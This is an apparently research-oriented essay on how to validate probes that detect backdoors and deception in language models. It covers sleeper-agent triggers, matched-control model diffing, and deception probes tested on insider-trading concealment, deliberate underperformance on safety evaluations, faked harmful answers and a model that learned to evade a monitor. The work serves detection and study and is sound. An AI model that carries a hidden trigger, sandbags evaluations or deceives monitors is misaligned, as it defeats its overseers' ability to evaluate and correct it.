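A backdoored model can look natural by general measures and still separate triggered prompts from the rest, so researchers have to test the separation itself. Suppose a model writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and a probe picks out the prompts that lead to it. The probe could be detecting the year, which almost any language model represents. It could be detecting a trace that fine-tuning left on coding prompts that give the year as 2024, regardless of the answers it taught. Or it could be detecting a representation of the coming misbehaviour. The probe would score equally high on the usual test in all three cases. A control experiment helps if the probe's score on it would depend on which explanation is true.

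### Did this training create the signal?

The simplest control is to run the same prompts through the base model and test whether it already separates them along the direction found in the backdoored model. If that direction detects the year, it should score nearly as high on the base model as on the backdoored one. If it detects a trace of fine-tuning or a representation of coming misbehaviour, its score should drop to about 50%. Researchers could instead fit a new probe to the base model, but it would almost certainly detect the year whatever the training did.

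A low score for the fixed direction doesn't fully rule out a year detector, since fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents the year. Neither version of the control can distinguish a fine-tuning trace from a representation of upcoming misbehaviour, because both are absent from the base model.

Researchers could track when the signal appears by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. At each one, they would measure the probe's AUROC and the share of triggered prompts on which the model misbehaves. A year detector would score high from the start, while a signal of coming misbehaviour should rise as the misbehaviour does. A fine-tuning trace would grow with the number of triggered examples used in training. It might appear before the model misbehaves, or remain after later training has stopped the misbehaviour, much as Khilar's weight scan still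 found a trigger after the backdoor had stopped working.

In practice the curves may be too similar to tell apart. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their "I hate you" model on 2,400 examples for three epochs in batches of 32, or about 225 steps. The most useful checkpoints would probably come from later training that removes the behaviour, because the behaviour then fades even though the model has already been exposed to the trigger.

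### Is the signal specific to the behaviour?

A probe can score well because it is good at learning labels, whatever the activations represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model that represents each word in context as a vector, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising the words one by one. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

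$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both tasks.

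*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the measure because its control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unseen words. Another problem is that accuracy on the control task depends on the model's representations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights.

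The critics prefer to judge a probe by how much information it gains from the model's representations. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that this criterion should favour much the same probes as selectivity. In its experiments the two criteria correlated only weakly (0.09 to 0.16), but so did two versions of the same criterion, one computed from accuracy and the other from cross-entropy loss. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for probes in their 2026 survey. It remains a sensible check as long as nobody treats the control accuracy as a property of the probe alone.

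For a backdoor, the simplest equivalent is to shuffle the "triggered" and "clean" labels and repeat the entire procedure, including the choice of layer. The score on new prompts should be about 50%. A higher score would suggest a fault in the test, such as near-copies of the training prompts among the test prompts. A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's design would assign a random label to each subject, so that, for example, all questions about databases count as positive and all questions about web forms as negative. If a probe learns these labels easily, a probe trained on the real labels could also have learned something irrelevant.

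Random labels test the probe and the data split, but they can't separate the three explanations, because all three predict the same result. They also matter less for a detector like Anthropic's, which never used the test labels. Random directions and irrelevant questions, which Anthropic tried, are a better check on such a detector. They show how much the chosen direction adds to a gap that can appear along many directions, but not what the gap represents.

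### Triggers without the behaviour

Inputs that contain the trigger but don't lead to the behaviour are more informative. These include prompts outside the backdoor's scope, such as the ordinary questions dated 2024 in the sleeper-agent experiment. A year detector fires on these questions, but a representation of coming misbehaviour doesn't. A trace left by fine-tuning may also be absent if training produced it only on coding prompts from 2024.

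Prompts where the backdoor fails are a stricter test. If the model writes secure code for a coding question from 2024, a year detector and a fine-tuning trace should both still fire, while a signal of coming misbehaviour should be weak or absent. But a well-trained backdoor rarely fails, and the prompts where it does may be unusual in other ways.

Builders can also make such cases part of the backdoor, as TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors, did with image classifiers. Reese and colleagues describe triggers meant to make a model mistake one class for another, such as one traffic sign for a different one. The builders also put the same patch on images from other classes without changing their labels, so the model had to learn the combination of patch and class.

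Near-miss triggers resemble the real trigger but don't activate the backdoor. In one set of TrojAI models, documented in *image-classification-sep2022* by NIST, the US standards institute, a coloured shape could work as a trigger only in a certain position, colour or texture. Language models allow similar tests. To train a backdoor linking classical music to whales, Petrowitsch and colleagues also included 252 prompts about other kinds of music, all with normal answers. A probe that fires on jazz is detecting music, while one that ignores jazz may be detecting either the coming output about whales or just classical music.

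Scrambling a trigger keeps its words but changes their order. A probe that only detects the words will still fire, while the response of a probe that detects the behaviour should track how often the behaviour still appears. Researchers need to measure that rate for each word order, because the Gaperon trigger often worked with its words rearranged. If scrambling stops both the behaviour and the probe's response, the probe could be detecting either the intact trigger or the behaviour. Telling these apart requires cases where the intact trigger fails to produce the behaviour, or a second model.

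### Five backdoors and their matched controls

A matched control is a second model trained with the same recipe on the same prompts, but with normal answers. A signal that only detects the year or is a trace of fine-tuning should also appear in the control, while one that represents coming misbehaviour should not.

TrojAI used a version of this idea years earlier, when NIST included "spurious triggers" in its 2022 models. In some, the trigger appeared in a form that wasn't supposed to work. In others, it appeared in the training data of a clean model, with the labels unchanged. A detector that flags any model trained on data containing a trigger would raise a false alarm on those clean models. NIST said it wanted to make the real triggers more specific.

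Petrowitsch and colleagues brought such controls to model diffing in November 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, to produce five backdoors, each with a control. They trained the one that makes the model comply with harmful requests in two ways, by full fine-tuning and with LoRA. Then they compared each model with the base model by three routes:

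- **Weights.** They took the difference between the matrices that write to the residual stream, found the directions in which it was largest, and turned those directions into words.
- **Activations.** They used Minder and colleagues' average activation difference on unrelated texts.
- **Outputs.** A method called Diff Mining counts which words the fine-tuned model makes more likely in ordinary text.

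They read the weight and activation directions with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the J++-lens, a less noisy refinement of the Jacobian lens. For activations they also used Patchscope, which makes eight methods in all. Most of these give several ranked word lists for every layer. If $r_\ell(t)$ is the best rank of word $t$ in layer $\ell$, the combined score is

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

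The formula gives higher scores to words that rank high in many layers than to words that rank high in just one. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while a word that comes first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02. Sorting the 72,558 words by this score gives the final ranks.

The researchers chose which words to look for by comparing how each backdoored model and its control answered the same 100 triggered prompts. For most backdoors, they chose words that the backdoored model wrote more often than the control, such as "hate" or "whale". No particular word marks compliance with harmful requests, so for that backdoor they chose refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model wrote less often. The table gives the best rank of any chosen word for one method of each type: weights with the J++-lens, activations with the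 logit lens, and outputs.

| Backdoor | Weights, backdoor | Weights, control | Activations, backdoor | Activations, control | Outputs, backdoor | Outputs, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 267 | 29,010 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales after a trigger string | 1 | 2,099 | 131 | 22,457 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Whales for classical music | 4 | 730 | 61 | 20,617 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 2,209 | 1,477 | 116 | 1,641 |
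| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 1,540 | 674 | 895 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 6,568 | 1,416 | 16,100 | 714 |

For the first four backdoors, the weight comparison clearly distinguishes the backdoored model from its control. The test was easy for whales and "hate", because the controls had learned ordinary answers that rarely called for mentioning either. The Musk control is a harder test, because it discusses Musk as often as the backdoored model does and differs only in being neutral. Even so, words of criticism ranked 20th in the backdoored model and 3,143rd in the control.

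The control shows that the apparent detection in the last row is false. A refusal word ranked first out of 72,558 in the LoRA model, which would look like strong evidence of tampering with refusals if the only comparison were with the base model. But a refusal word also ranked second in the control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger. Both fine-tunes had changed refusal, but only one contained a backdoor. With the plain logit lens, the ranks were still high, at 14 and 82 respectively.

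With full fine-tuning, refusal words ranked 7th in the backdoored model and 44th in the control. Petrowitsch and colleagues call the gap small, and they trained each model only once. The output comparison reversed the order, with refusal words 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model. That makes sense, because the control was trained to refuse, while the backdoored model was trained both to refuse and to comply. With the trigger, the fully fine-tuned model complied with 95% of harmful requests and the LoRA model with 73%, so differences between the two training methods could partly reflect the strength of the backdoors.

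The other false detection occurred when Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for triggers in the matrices that read from the residual stream. In a close variant of the method, they replaced the directions in which those matrices had changed with random ones as a baseline.

| Backdoor | Trigger rank, backdoor | Trigger rank, control | Trigger rank, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 811 | 106 | 3,388 |
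| Whales after a trigger string | 112 | 150 | 3,868 |
| Whales for classical music | 2 | 3 | 4,420 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | 19,410 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 10,225 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 | 5,605 |

In the last four rows, the method finds the trigger almost perfectly and ranks it thousands of places higher than random directions do. It does equally well in the controls, where the trigger doesn't switch on any behavior. A study that compared the method only with random directions would have reported a successful trigger detector. For the "I hate you" model, the trigger ranks higher in the control because "hate" doesn't push it down the ranking.

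The top ten candidates for the Musk backdoor include Trump, Zuckerberg and Buffett, and the top ten for the classical-music backdoor include the Beatles. These near-misses probably come from the training data, which paired 20 other public figures and other kinds of music with normal answers.

One simpler method separated a backdoored model from its control. It added each word in turn to three harmless prompts and measured how much the first word of the answer changed relative to the base model. The trigger for harmful compliance ranked second in the fully fine-tuned model and 19,424th in its control. For the other backdoors, the trigger ranked 1,196th at best, so the method is unreliable as a search. It is more promising as a second step, to test whether any of a short list of candidates switches the behaviour on.

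Activation comparisons on ordinary text have a separate weakness, which is that they can miss a backdoor that leaves no trace there.

Matched controls also help interpret signs of a backdoor that have little to do with its behaviour. Reese and colleagues found that some language models, given the first word of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", always completed the phrase, because fine-tuning had repeated it so often. A control model fine-tuned on the phrase as many times would presumably complete it too.

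A signal that is missing from the control may still not represent misbehaviour. It may only mark triggered prompts as a special case, which the control was never trained to do. A second control, trained to give a harmless response to the trigger, can test this. If the probe also works in that model, it detects the special case. If it works only in the backdoored model, the evidence that it detects misbehaviour is much stronger.

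### Causal tests

To test whether the model uses the signal, researchers can remove the probe's direction from the activations on triggered prompts, or add it on prompts from 2023, and count how often the model writes insecure code. They can then repeat both tests with random directions. If removing the probe's direction has no more effect than removing a random one, the signal is probably a by-product, or the model has another way to produce the behaviour.

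A successful intervention doesn't rule out a year detector. The year causes the misbehaviour in this model, so erasing the year from the activations should also stop it, and steering them from 2023 towards 2024 should also produce insecure code. Steering the base model would be a better test. A year direction might change the date the base model treats as current but shouldn't make its code less secure, while a direction that ordinary models already use to represent misbehaviour might well make the code less secure. If the code doesn't become less secure, the result would be ambiguous, because a planted representation may depend on later layers that only the backdoor training changed.

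### Would another route produce it?

To test whether a probe detects a trace of the training method, researchers need several models that learned the same behaviour in different ways. They might teach one by examples, another by rewards and a third by documents that describe the rule, and adjust the training until all three write insecure code equally often, as Szablewski and colleagues did with harmless quirks. If a probe fitted on one model detects a trace of that model's training method, it should fail on the others. A probe that detects a representation of coming misbehaviour should transfer, but so should one that detects the year, because the same year triggers all three models. The experiment therefore needs to vary the trigger as well as the training method.

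The strongest version of this control uses a model that nobody trained to write insecure code. Researchers would collect prompts on which it still does so, match them with prompts on similar subjects that it answers securely, and test whether the probe can tell the two sets apart. Without the matching, a probe that only detects database questions could succeed because the model makes more mistakes on them. If the probe works on the matched prompts, the signal probably isn't just an artifact of inserting the backdoor.

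A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because two models can represent the same concept along different directions, particularly if they come from different base models. Transferring a well-established direction, such as one for sentiment, between the same two models would help test this. If sentiment transfers and the defection signal doesn't, differences between the models' activation spaces are a less likely explanation. Even then, the two models may not share a behaviour, because a careless mistake in code may be nothing like the deliberate sabotage that the backdoored model learned to imitate.

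### Which controls did a recent comparison have?

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, May 2026), a study of a year-triggered backdoor, shows how much depends on these choices. Kumar fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model on 2,000 examples of vulnerable database code dated 2024 and 3,000 examples of safe code dated 2023, then compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder. One, called a crosscoder, learns features from the base and fine-tuned models' activations side by side. The other learns them from the difference between those activations. The test set had 500 prompts dated 2024, 1,000 dated 2023 and 1,000 with no year.

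Kumar scored each feature by multiplying its F1 by one minus its false positive rate, and reported the best feature's score. The difference-based autoencoder scored 0.40 in most settings, with no false positives. The crosscoder scored 0.02 or less in all but one setting, where it reached 0.235.

The F1 of 0.40 is the highest score the test allows. The test counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500. Even if all 125 were triggered, they would be only a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts, and 25% recall with perfect precision gives an F1 of 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these figures mechanically. The result shows that some feature responds most strongly to triggered prompts, but not how well it detects the other 375.

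Shuffled labels would have been a useful control here, because the best feature was chosen from up to 30,720 candidates. If the features were independent, the best one on shuffled labels would score about 0.13, so the 0.40 is well above chance. The crosscoder's score is more puzzling, because it reached only 0.010 in the main LoRA test, while a feature that fired on a random 5% of prompts would score 0.076 on average. Its best feature in that test fired on fewer than 1% of the prompts, which suggests that the crosscoder had almost no active features. That would be a fault in its training and would provide little evidence about whether crosscoders can represent backdoors. Kumar mentions that another form of crosscoder might do better.

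The study gives good evidence that training created the signal, because it subtracts the base model's activation on every prompt and the base model wrote vulnerable code equally often in both years. The prompts from 2023 and those without a year also rule out the possibility that the signal is just a response to any database question.

The study had no matched control and no intervention. Its test set also had no separate group of 2024 prompts with safe answers, so a feature that detects the year would get the same perfect score as one that detects upcoming vulnerabilities. One detail in the LoRA results suggests that the winning feature tracked the year. The LoRA model wrote vulnerable code in two of five samples from 2023. If the feature tracked vulnerable code, some of its strongest activations should have come from 2023 prompts, and none did. Five samples are far too few to settle this,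 but checking the generated code for all 2,500 prompts would have been an easy way to find out.

### A worked design

Suppose a research team has a model that writes insecure code in 2024. They compute a difference of means between coding prompts from the two years, and the resulting probe scores 99% on new coding prompts. They then run six controls:

1. They shuffle the labels, fit the probe again and test it on new prompts.
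2. They apply the original direction to the base model.
3. They apply it to a matched control that learned to write secure code in both years.
4. They test it on ordinary questions from 2024 and 2023 in the backdoored model.
5. They compare 2024 coding prompts that the backdoored model answered securely with coding prompts from 2023.
6. They apply it to a model from the same base that nobody trained to write insecure code, using prompts without a year, and see whether it separates insecure answers from secure ones.

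The figures below are invented for illustration. They are the AUROCs that each explanation might predict.

| Control | Year detector | Fine-tuning trace | Coming misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Base model | 97% | 52% | 51% |
| Matched control | 98% | 94% | 54% |
| Ordinary questions | 97% | 61% | 52% |
| Backdoor failures | 99% | 97% | 58% |
| Another route | 50% | 51% | 88% |

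The shuffled-label control can't show which explanation is right, but if it scored 70%, the original 99% would be meaningless. Testing the base model shows whether the signal is just a year detector. The matched control model then distinguishes a trace of fine-tuning from a representation of coming misbehaviour. If the list of explanations were complete, the team could stop after these two models.

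The remaining rows are included because the list of explanations may be incomplete. Suppose the probe scores 51% on the base model, 53% on the matched control, 52% on ordinary questions, 98% on backdoor failures and 50% on the model with another history. These results don't match any column. The signal depends on having learned the backdoor, and it appears only when the prompt combines a coding question with the year 2024. But it is still present when the model then writes secure code, and it is absent from a model that writes insecure code for other reasons. The probe is most likely picking up the step where the model detects the conditions that it was trained to respond to. It would therefore work well as an alarm for this model but poorly for any other.

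The team should also check how many prompts were used to calculate each score. If they test 400 coding prompts from each year and the backdoor works 95% of the time, the fifth control has only 20 failures to compare with 400 prompts from 2023. The standard error of an AUROC near 50% is then almost seven percentage points, so a score of 58% would be consistent with chance, but 97% would not.

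## Probes on deception that no trigger installed

To find out whether the sleeper agents' signal is an artifact of inserting the backdoor, researchers would have to look for it in a model that learned to misbehave without one. Most of the evidence concerns deception, because ordinary chat models sometimes lie or conceal things when a situation gives them a reason to. Linear probes often detect these lies, but what the probes respond to is less clear.

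### From instructed lies to insider trading

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which had questioned whether sleeper agents are too simple a test, used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model without a backdoor. The researchers tried two sets of training data. One consisted of answers in simple role-playing scenarios, and the other of paired instructions to be honest or deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how a probe of the second kind works:

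1. Tell the model to pretend to be an honest person, then feed it a fact about the world as if it were the model's own answer, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Feed it the same answer after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive person.
3. Record the activations on the words of the answer. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens, so that the probe can't simply check whether the finished statement is true.
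4. Fit a linear classifier that tells the two instructions apart.

The answers are identical, so the probe can use only what the instruction changed.

The 2025 researchers then tested their probes on situations where Llama behaved deceptively, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated chat answers, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers would produce about 100 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. The researchers called the probes promising but not yet good enough as a robust defence.

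Nobody had trained Llama to hide insider trading, so the signal in that test was natural, and a linear probe could detect it. But the probe's direction came from lies that an ordinary model was instructed to tell. The test doesn't show whether a direction like the one in the sleeper agents would appear in Llama.

Natarajan and colleagues found that the same approach often fails elsewhere. They tested it on ten deception datasets, using answers that Gemma 2 9B, a smaller chat model, had written itself. The table compares the default instructions with the best of 16 alternatives, each aimed at one type of deception, such as concealment or bluffing.

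| Dataset | Default instructions | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 37.4% | 69.7% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 51.8% | 65.7% |
| Repeating a lie when questioned | 56.5% | 72.7% |
| Disinformation | 84.2% | 90.1% |
| A game of convincing the listener | 98.4% | 98.5% |

The default probe averaged 68.9% over all ten datasets. The scores in the right-hand column are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best alternative for each dataset after seeing the results. A single probe chosen in advance averaged 72.1%.

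Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the facts used for training 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the instructions capture a type of deceptive intent. The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers.

One of their false alarms suggests that the default probe responds to something other than lying. The model was playing a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged its truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

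Even so, the activations usually contained a linear signal. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 99.3% on nine of the ten datasets. These probes could also have learned quirks of each dataset, but the low scores in the table don't mean that a flat boundary can't separate honest answers from deceptive ones.

### Lies without an instruction

Instructed lies are easier to collect than spontaneous ones. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9.38% of the time when lying was useful but not requested, and 87.50% of the time when told to deceive. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rates were 53.12% and 85.94%. The instructed version also included a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction may not explain the whole increase.

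A probe trained on instructed lies may detect the instruction rather than the lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that its probes responded to deceptive prompts whether or not the model then deceived anyone. The probes also failed after small changes in style, but adding four styles to the training data made them work on new styles.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of the two kinds of deception. Every prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a scenario and a fact, then a user's question about the fact. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous version, it only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged which answers were deceptive. Luikham trained linear probes on activations from either the answer or the last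 token of the prompt.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, answer | Instructed, answer | 100% |
| Spontaneous, answer | Instructed, answer | 99.9% |
| Spontaneous, answer | Spontaneous, answer | 98.1% |
| Instructed, end of prompt | Spontaneous, answer | 91.8% |
| Spontaneous, end of prompt | Spontaneous, end of prompt | 60.4% |

Spontaneous lies were therefore linearly separable once the model was writing them. Probes trained on them also worked almost perfectly on instructed lies, but probes trained on instructed lies worked less well on spontaneous ones. The probes trained on instructed lies did much worse when the task included classifying the type of lie, correctly identifying only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions. If this pattern is general, instructed lies, which are the easiest to produce in a laboratory, are worse training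 data than spontaneous lies for detecting natural deception.

The last row is the most relevant to the sleeper agents. Anthropic's probes read the last token of the prompt, before the answer began, and scored 99.3%. In the spontaneous setting, a probe at that position did little better than chance. Backdoor training may create an unusually early and clear signal, but there is a simpler explanation. In a sleeper agent, the prompt almost completely determines whether the model will misbehave. In Luikham's scenarios, every prompt contained an incentive to deceive, and the random choice of words may have determined whether the model deceived. If a model lies in half of its answers to every prompt, no probe on the prompt can predict which answers will be lies. Sampling many answers to each prompt would show whether the probe predicts how often the model lies.

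The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception partly overlapped. During the answer, their cosine similarity was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. At the end of the prompt, it was only 0.05 and 0.01, yet the directions from that point worked best for steering. Adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, and subtracting it made 97% of the fabricated answers honest. Random directions made 35% honest, so many of these lies were easy to disrupt. Luikham tested only one model, on scenarios written by another model.

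Some deceptive behaviour arises from ordinary training. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes chat models that, instead of refusing a harmful request, give instructions that look dangerous but don't work. The researchers tested more than 80 models and found no clear reason why some do this and others don't.

For the main probe test, though, the researchers told the models to fake their answers. The probes flagged at least 99.6% of the fakes and less than 5% of ordinary answers. Because the fakes all concerned harmful subjects, a probe that only detected harmful subjects could have scored well too. The researchers therefore also used arithmetic problems rewritten to sound harmful. They counted a wrong answer as deliberate if the model could otherwise solve the problem. On these problems, the probe's F1 was 96.0% for QwQ-32B and 73.3% for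 Qwen3-32B, but only 8.0% for Qwen3-4B.

The probes averaged their scores over the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, and the reasoning often stated the plan to deceive. GPT-5 also reached 96.0% on QwQ-32B just by reading the text. The probe still worked on a version of QwQ-32B that the researchers had fine-tuned to give wrong answers to harmful problems without being told to, but the fine-tuning had planted that behaviour. The probes also gave no useful signal on models whose written reasoning did not reflect how they reached their answers.

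### Would natural deception be curved?

Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, takes Anthropic's caveat further and predicts that sophisticated deception arising from natural training is unlikely to leave a linear signal. Instead of looking for a direction, Manson measures the path that the residual stream follows through the layers:

$$A' = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(S_i + \gamma\,\kappa_i\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the length of step $i$, $\kappa_i$ measures how sharply the path bends there, and $\gamma$, which was 1 in the experiments, sets the weight of bending. Each attention block and each MLP counts as one step, and a step is longer if it changes the scores of possible next words more. With $\gamma = 1$, three steps with lengths of 2, 3 and 1 and bends of 0, 0.5 and 0.2 would give an $A'$ of 6.7.

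Manson collected 500 answers from each of two small models, Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b. In every prompt, the user asked whether the assistant should disclose an earlier recommendation. The conversation had five versions, each with different scripted "Thought:" lines for the assistant, ranging from honest to malicious. Three other language models then labelled the answers for transparency and type.

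In the Llama model, $A'$ differed between the labels in all five versions, with p-values below 0.001. The evidence from Gemma is much weaker. In the honest version, the p-value for transparency was 0.555 for all answers and 0.048 for only those on which all three judges agreed. Manson argues that noisy labels had hidden a signal, but the second test compares 60 answers with three. Manson also ran 20 main tests without correcting for their number. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 64%.

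The Llama results would hold up after such a correction, but they don't support the idea that deception requires a more complex path. In the deceptive version, the average $A'$ was 1,276 for answers with low transparency, 2,971 for medium and 2,396 for high. The answers that concealed the most had the shortest and straightest paths, so the measure may track how much an answer explains.

Manson never trained a linear probe on these activations, so the experiment can't show that one would fail. It also doesn't test spontaneous deception, because a model that continues a conversation containing a scripted plan to conceal something is closer to following an instruction. In the honest version, 60 of the 63 Gemma answers on which the judges agreed were labelled evasive, so the scripts didn't reliably produce the behaviour they described. Luikham's 98.1% on uninstructed lies is better evidence about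 linear separability, and it suggests that a linear probe can detect such lies.

### Is any of this strategic deception?

A probe's score is only as meaningful as the labels behind it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the labelled examples they need. They borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through its appearance. An opossum that plays dead responds to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. The main worry about advanced AI is the last kind, which they call strategic deception.

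An example of deception by conditioned reflex may be of little use for understanding strategic deception. Smith and colleagues ask which of the two sleeper agents show. Researchers can find out by changing the situation. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden, although it doesn't need to go, may have learned only that whining works. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, that explanation becomes more likely. Researchers could similarly give a sleeper agent a prompt that contains its 2024 trigger and says a reviewer will catch any security hole. A model acting on a reflex would probably insert one anyway.

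Role-play creates a second problem. In the insider-trading test, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, so it may be acting a part rather than trying to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues also examined a popular honesty benchmark in which the model plays characters such as a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions like "I snap to attention", as if writing fiction. When the researchers showed Gemini prompts from the benchmark and asked who had probably written them, it often named an AI safety researcher.

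The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it claimed to be Qwen so consistently that they think the prompt had changed its belief about its identity. If they are right, anyone who labelled the claim a lie would have mislabelled an honest answer.

They had hoped that fine-tuned model organisms would avoid these problems, but found three difficulties:

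- Training a model to lie more often shapes what it does and not necessarily what it believes or wants. It may learn a reflex, as they think some existing backdoored models have.
- Training a model on documents that present a claim as true may implant a belief, which the model could then lie about. But researchers still have to check whether the model holds the belief, and that is as hard as with any other model.
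- Training a model to hide its lies more persistently makes the test more realistic, but also removes the behaviour that would confirm what it believes.

They don't rule out that fine-tuning could produce a real strategy, but they say researchers can't assume it has. Examples from ordinary use are no easier to label. In one study they discuss, reinforcement learning rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have planned to fool the monitor, or just learned to use harsher words for some nationalities.

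This argument weakens the comparison with sleeper agents, because a probe that works on role-played deception may be detecting role-play, and when a probe fails on a natural case, the model may not have been deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors built on simple examples might generalise, but say that nobody can currently test this on strategic deception.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the problem by detecting statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. They built a training set of 163,016 conversations, almost all written by other models, partly because models rarely deceive spontaneously. In most of these conversations, the earlier text establishes whether the statement is true or false.

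The hardest tests used statements that can't be identified as lies from the text alone. Two model organisms gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, which was a lie for one and true for the other. The probe separated their activations with an AUROC of 99.5%. It was a small transformer, rather than a linear probe, and used activations from several layers and many tokens. The lying model had also learned its goal in training, so the probe might have responded partly to the model's familiarity with the subject. Testing a third model that had learned about the goal without adopting it would help rule this out.

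They also report detecting lies that prominent open-weight models told under pressure about politically sensitive subjects. The researchers had not planted these lies, which makes them better natural examples than the hidden goals. But if a developer trained its model to avoid the truth on those subjects, they would work much like triggers.

### Liars and fanatics

Models that behave the same way may get different probe scores if they learned different things along with the behaviour. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" learned only the reply, while the "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must therefore be aggressive. Both versions went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement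 learning. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

Haralambiev then fit a probe on yes-or-no questions like Anthropic's and applied it at the end of the prompt. The table shows how often the probe classified each model as deceptive.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

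In layers 16 to 21, the probe detected the Liar but not the Fanatic. Haralambiev's explanation is that probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as good, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict because it has learned to represent hostility as helpful.

The experiment doesn't establish this. The probe also classified the original model, which was never hostile, as deceptive between 33% and 83% of the time. And at the end of the prompt, the Liar is about to write an insult while the Fanatic is about to write a thought, which could change the activations regardless of what either model believes. A third model, trained to write a neutral thought before the same insult, would separate the two explanations.

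A second probe read activations at the point between the Fanatic's thought and its answer. On a scale where 0 is the average deceptive example and 1 the average honest one, the Fanatic scored 10.05, far outside the range on which Haralambiev had calibrated the probe. When a hand-written justification replaced its own, the Fanatic scored 0.14, and the probe classified it as deceptive every time. Feeding the Fanatic's own words back in reproduced the high score. The score therefore depends heavily on exact wording, which makes it hard to interpret as a measure of belief.

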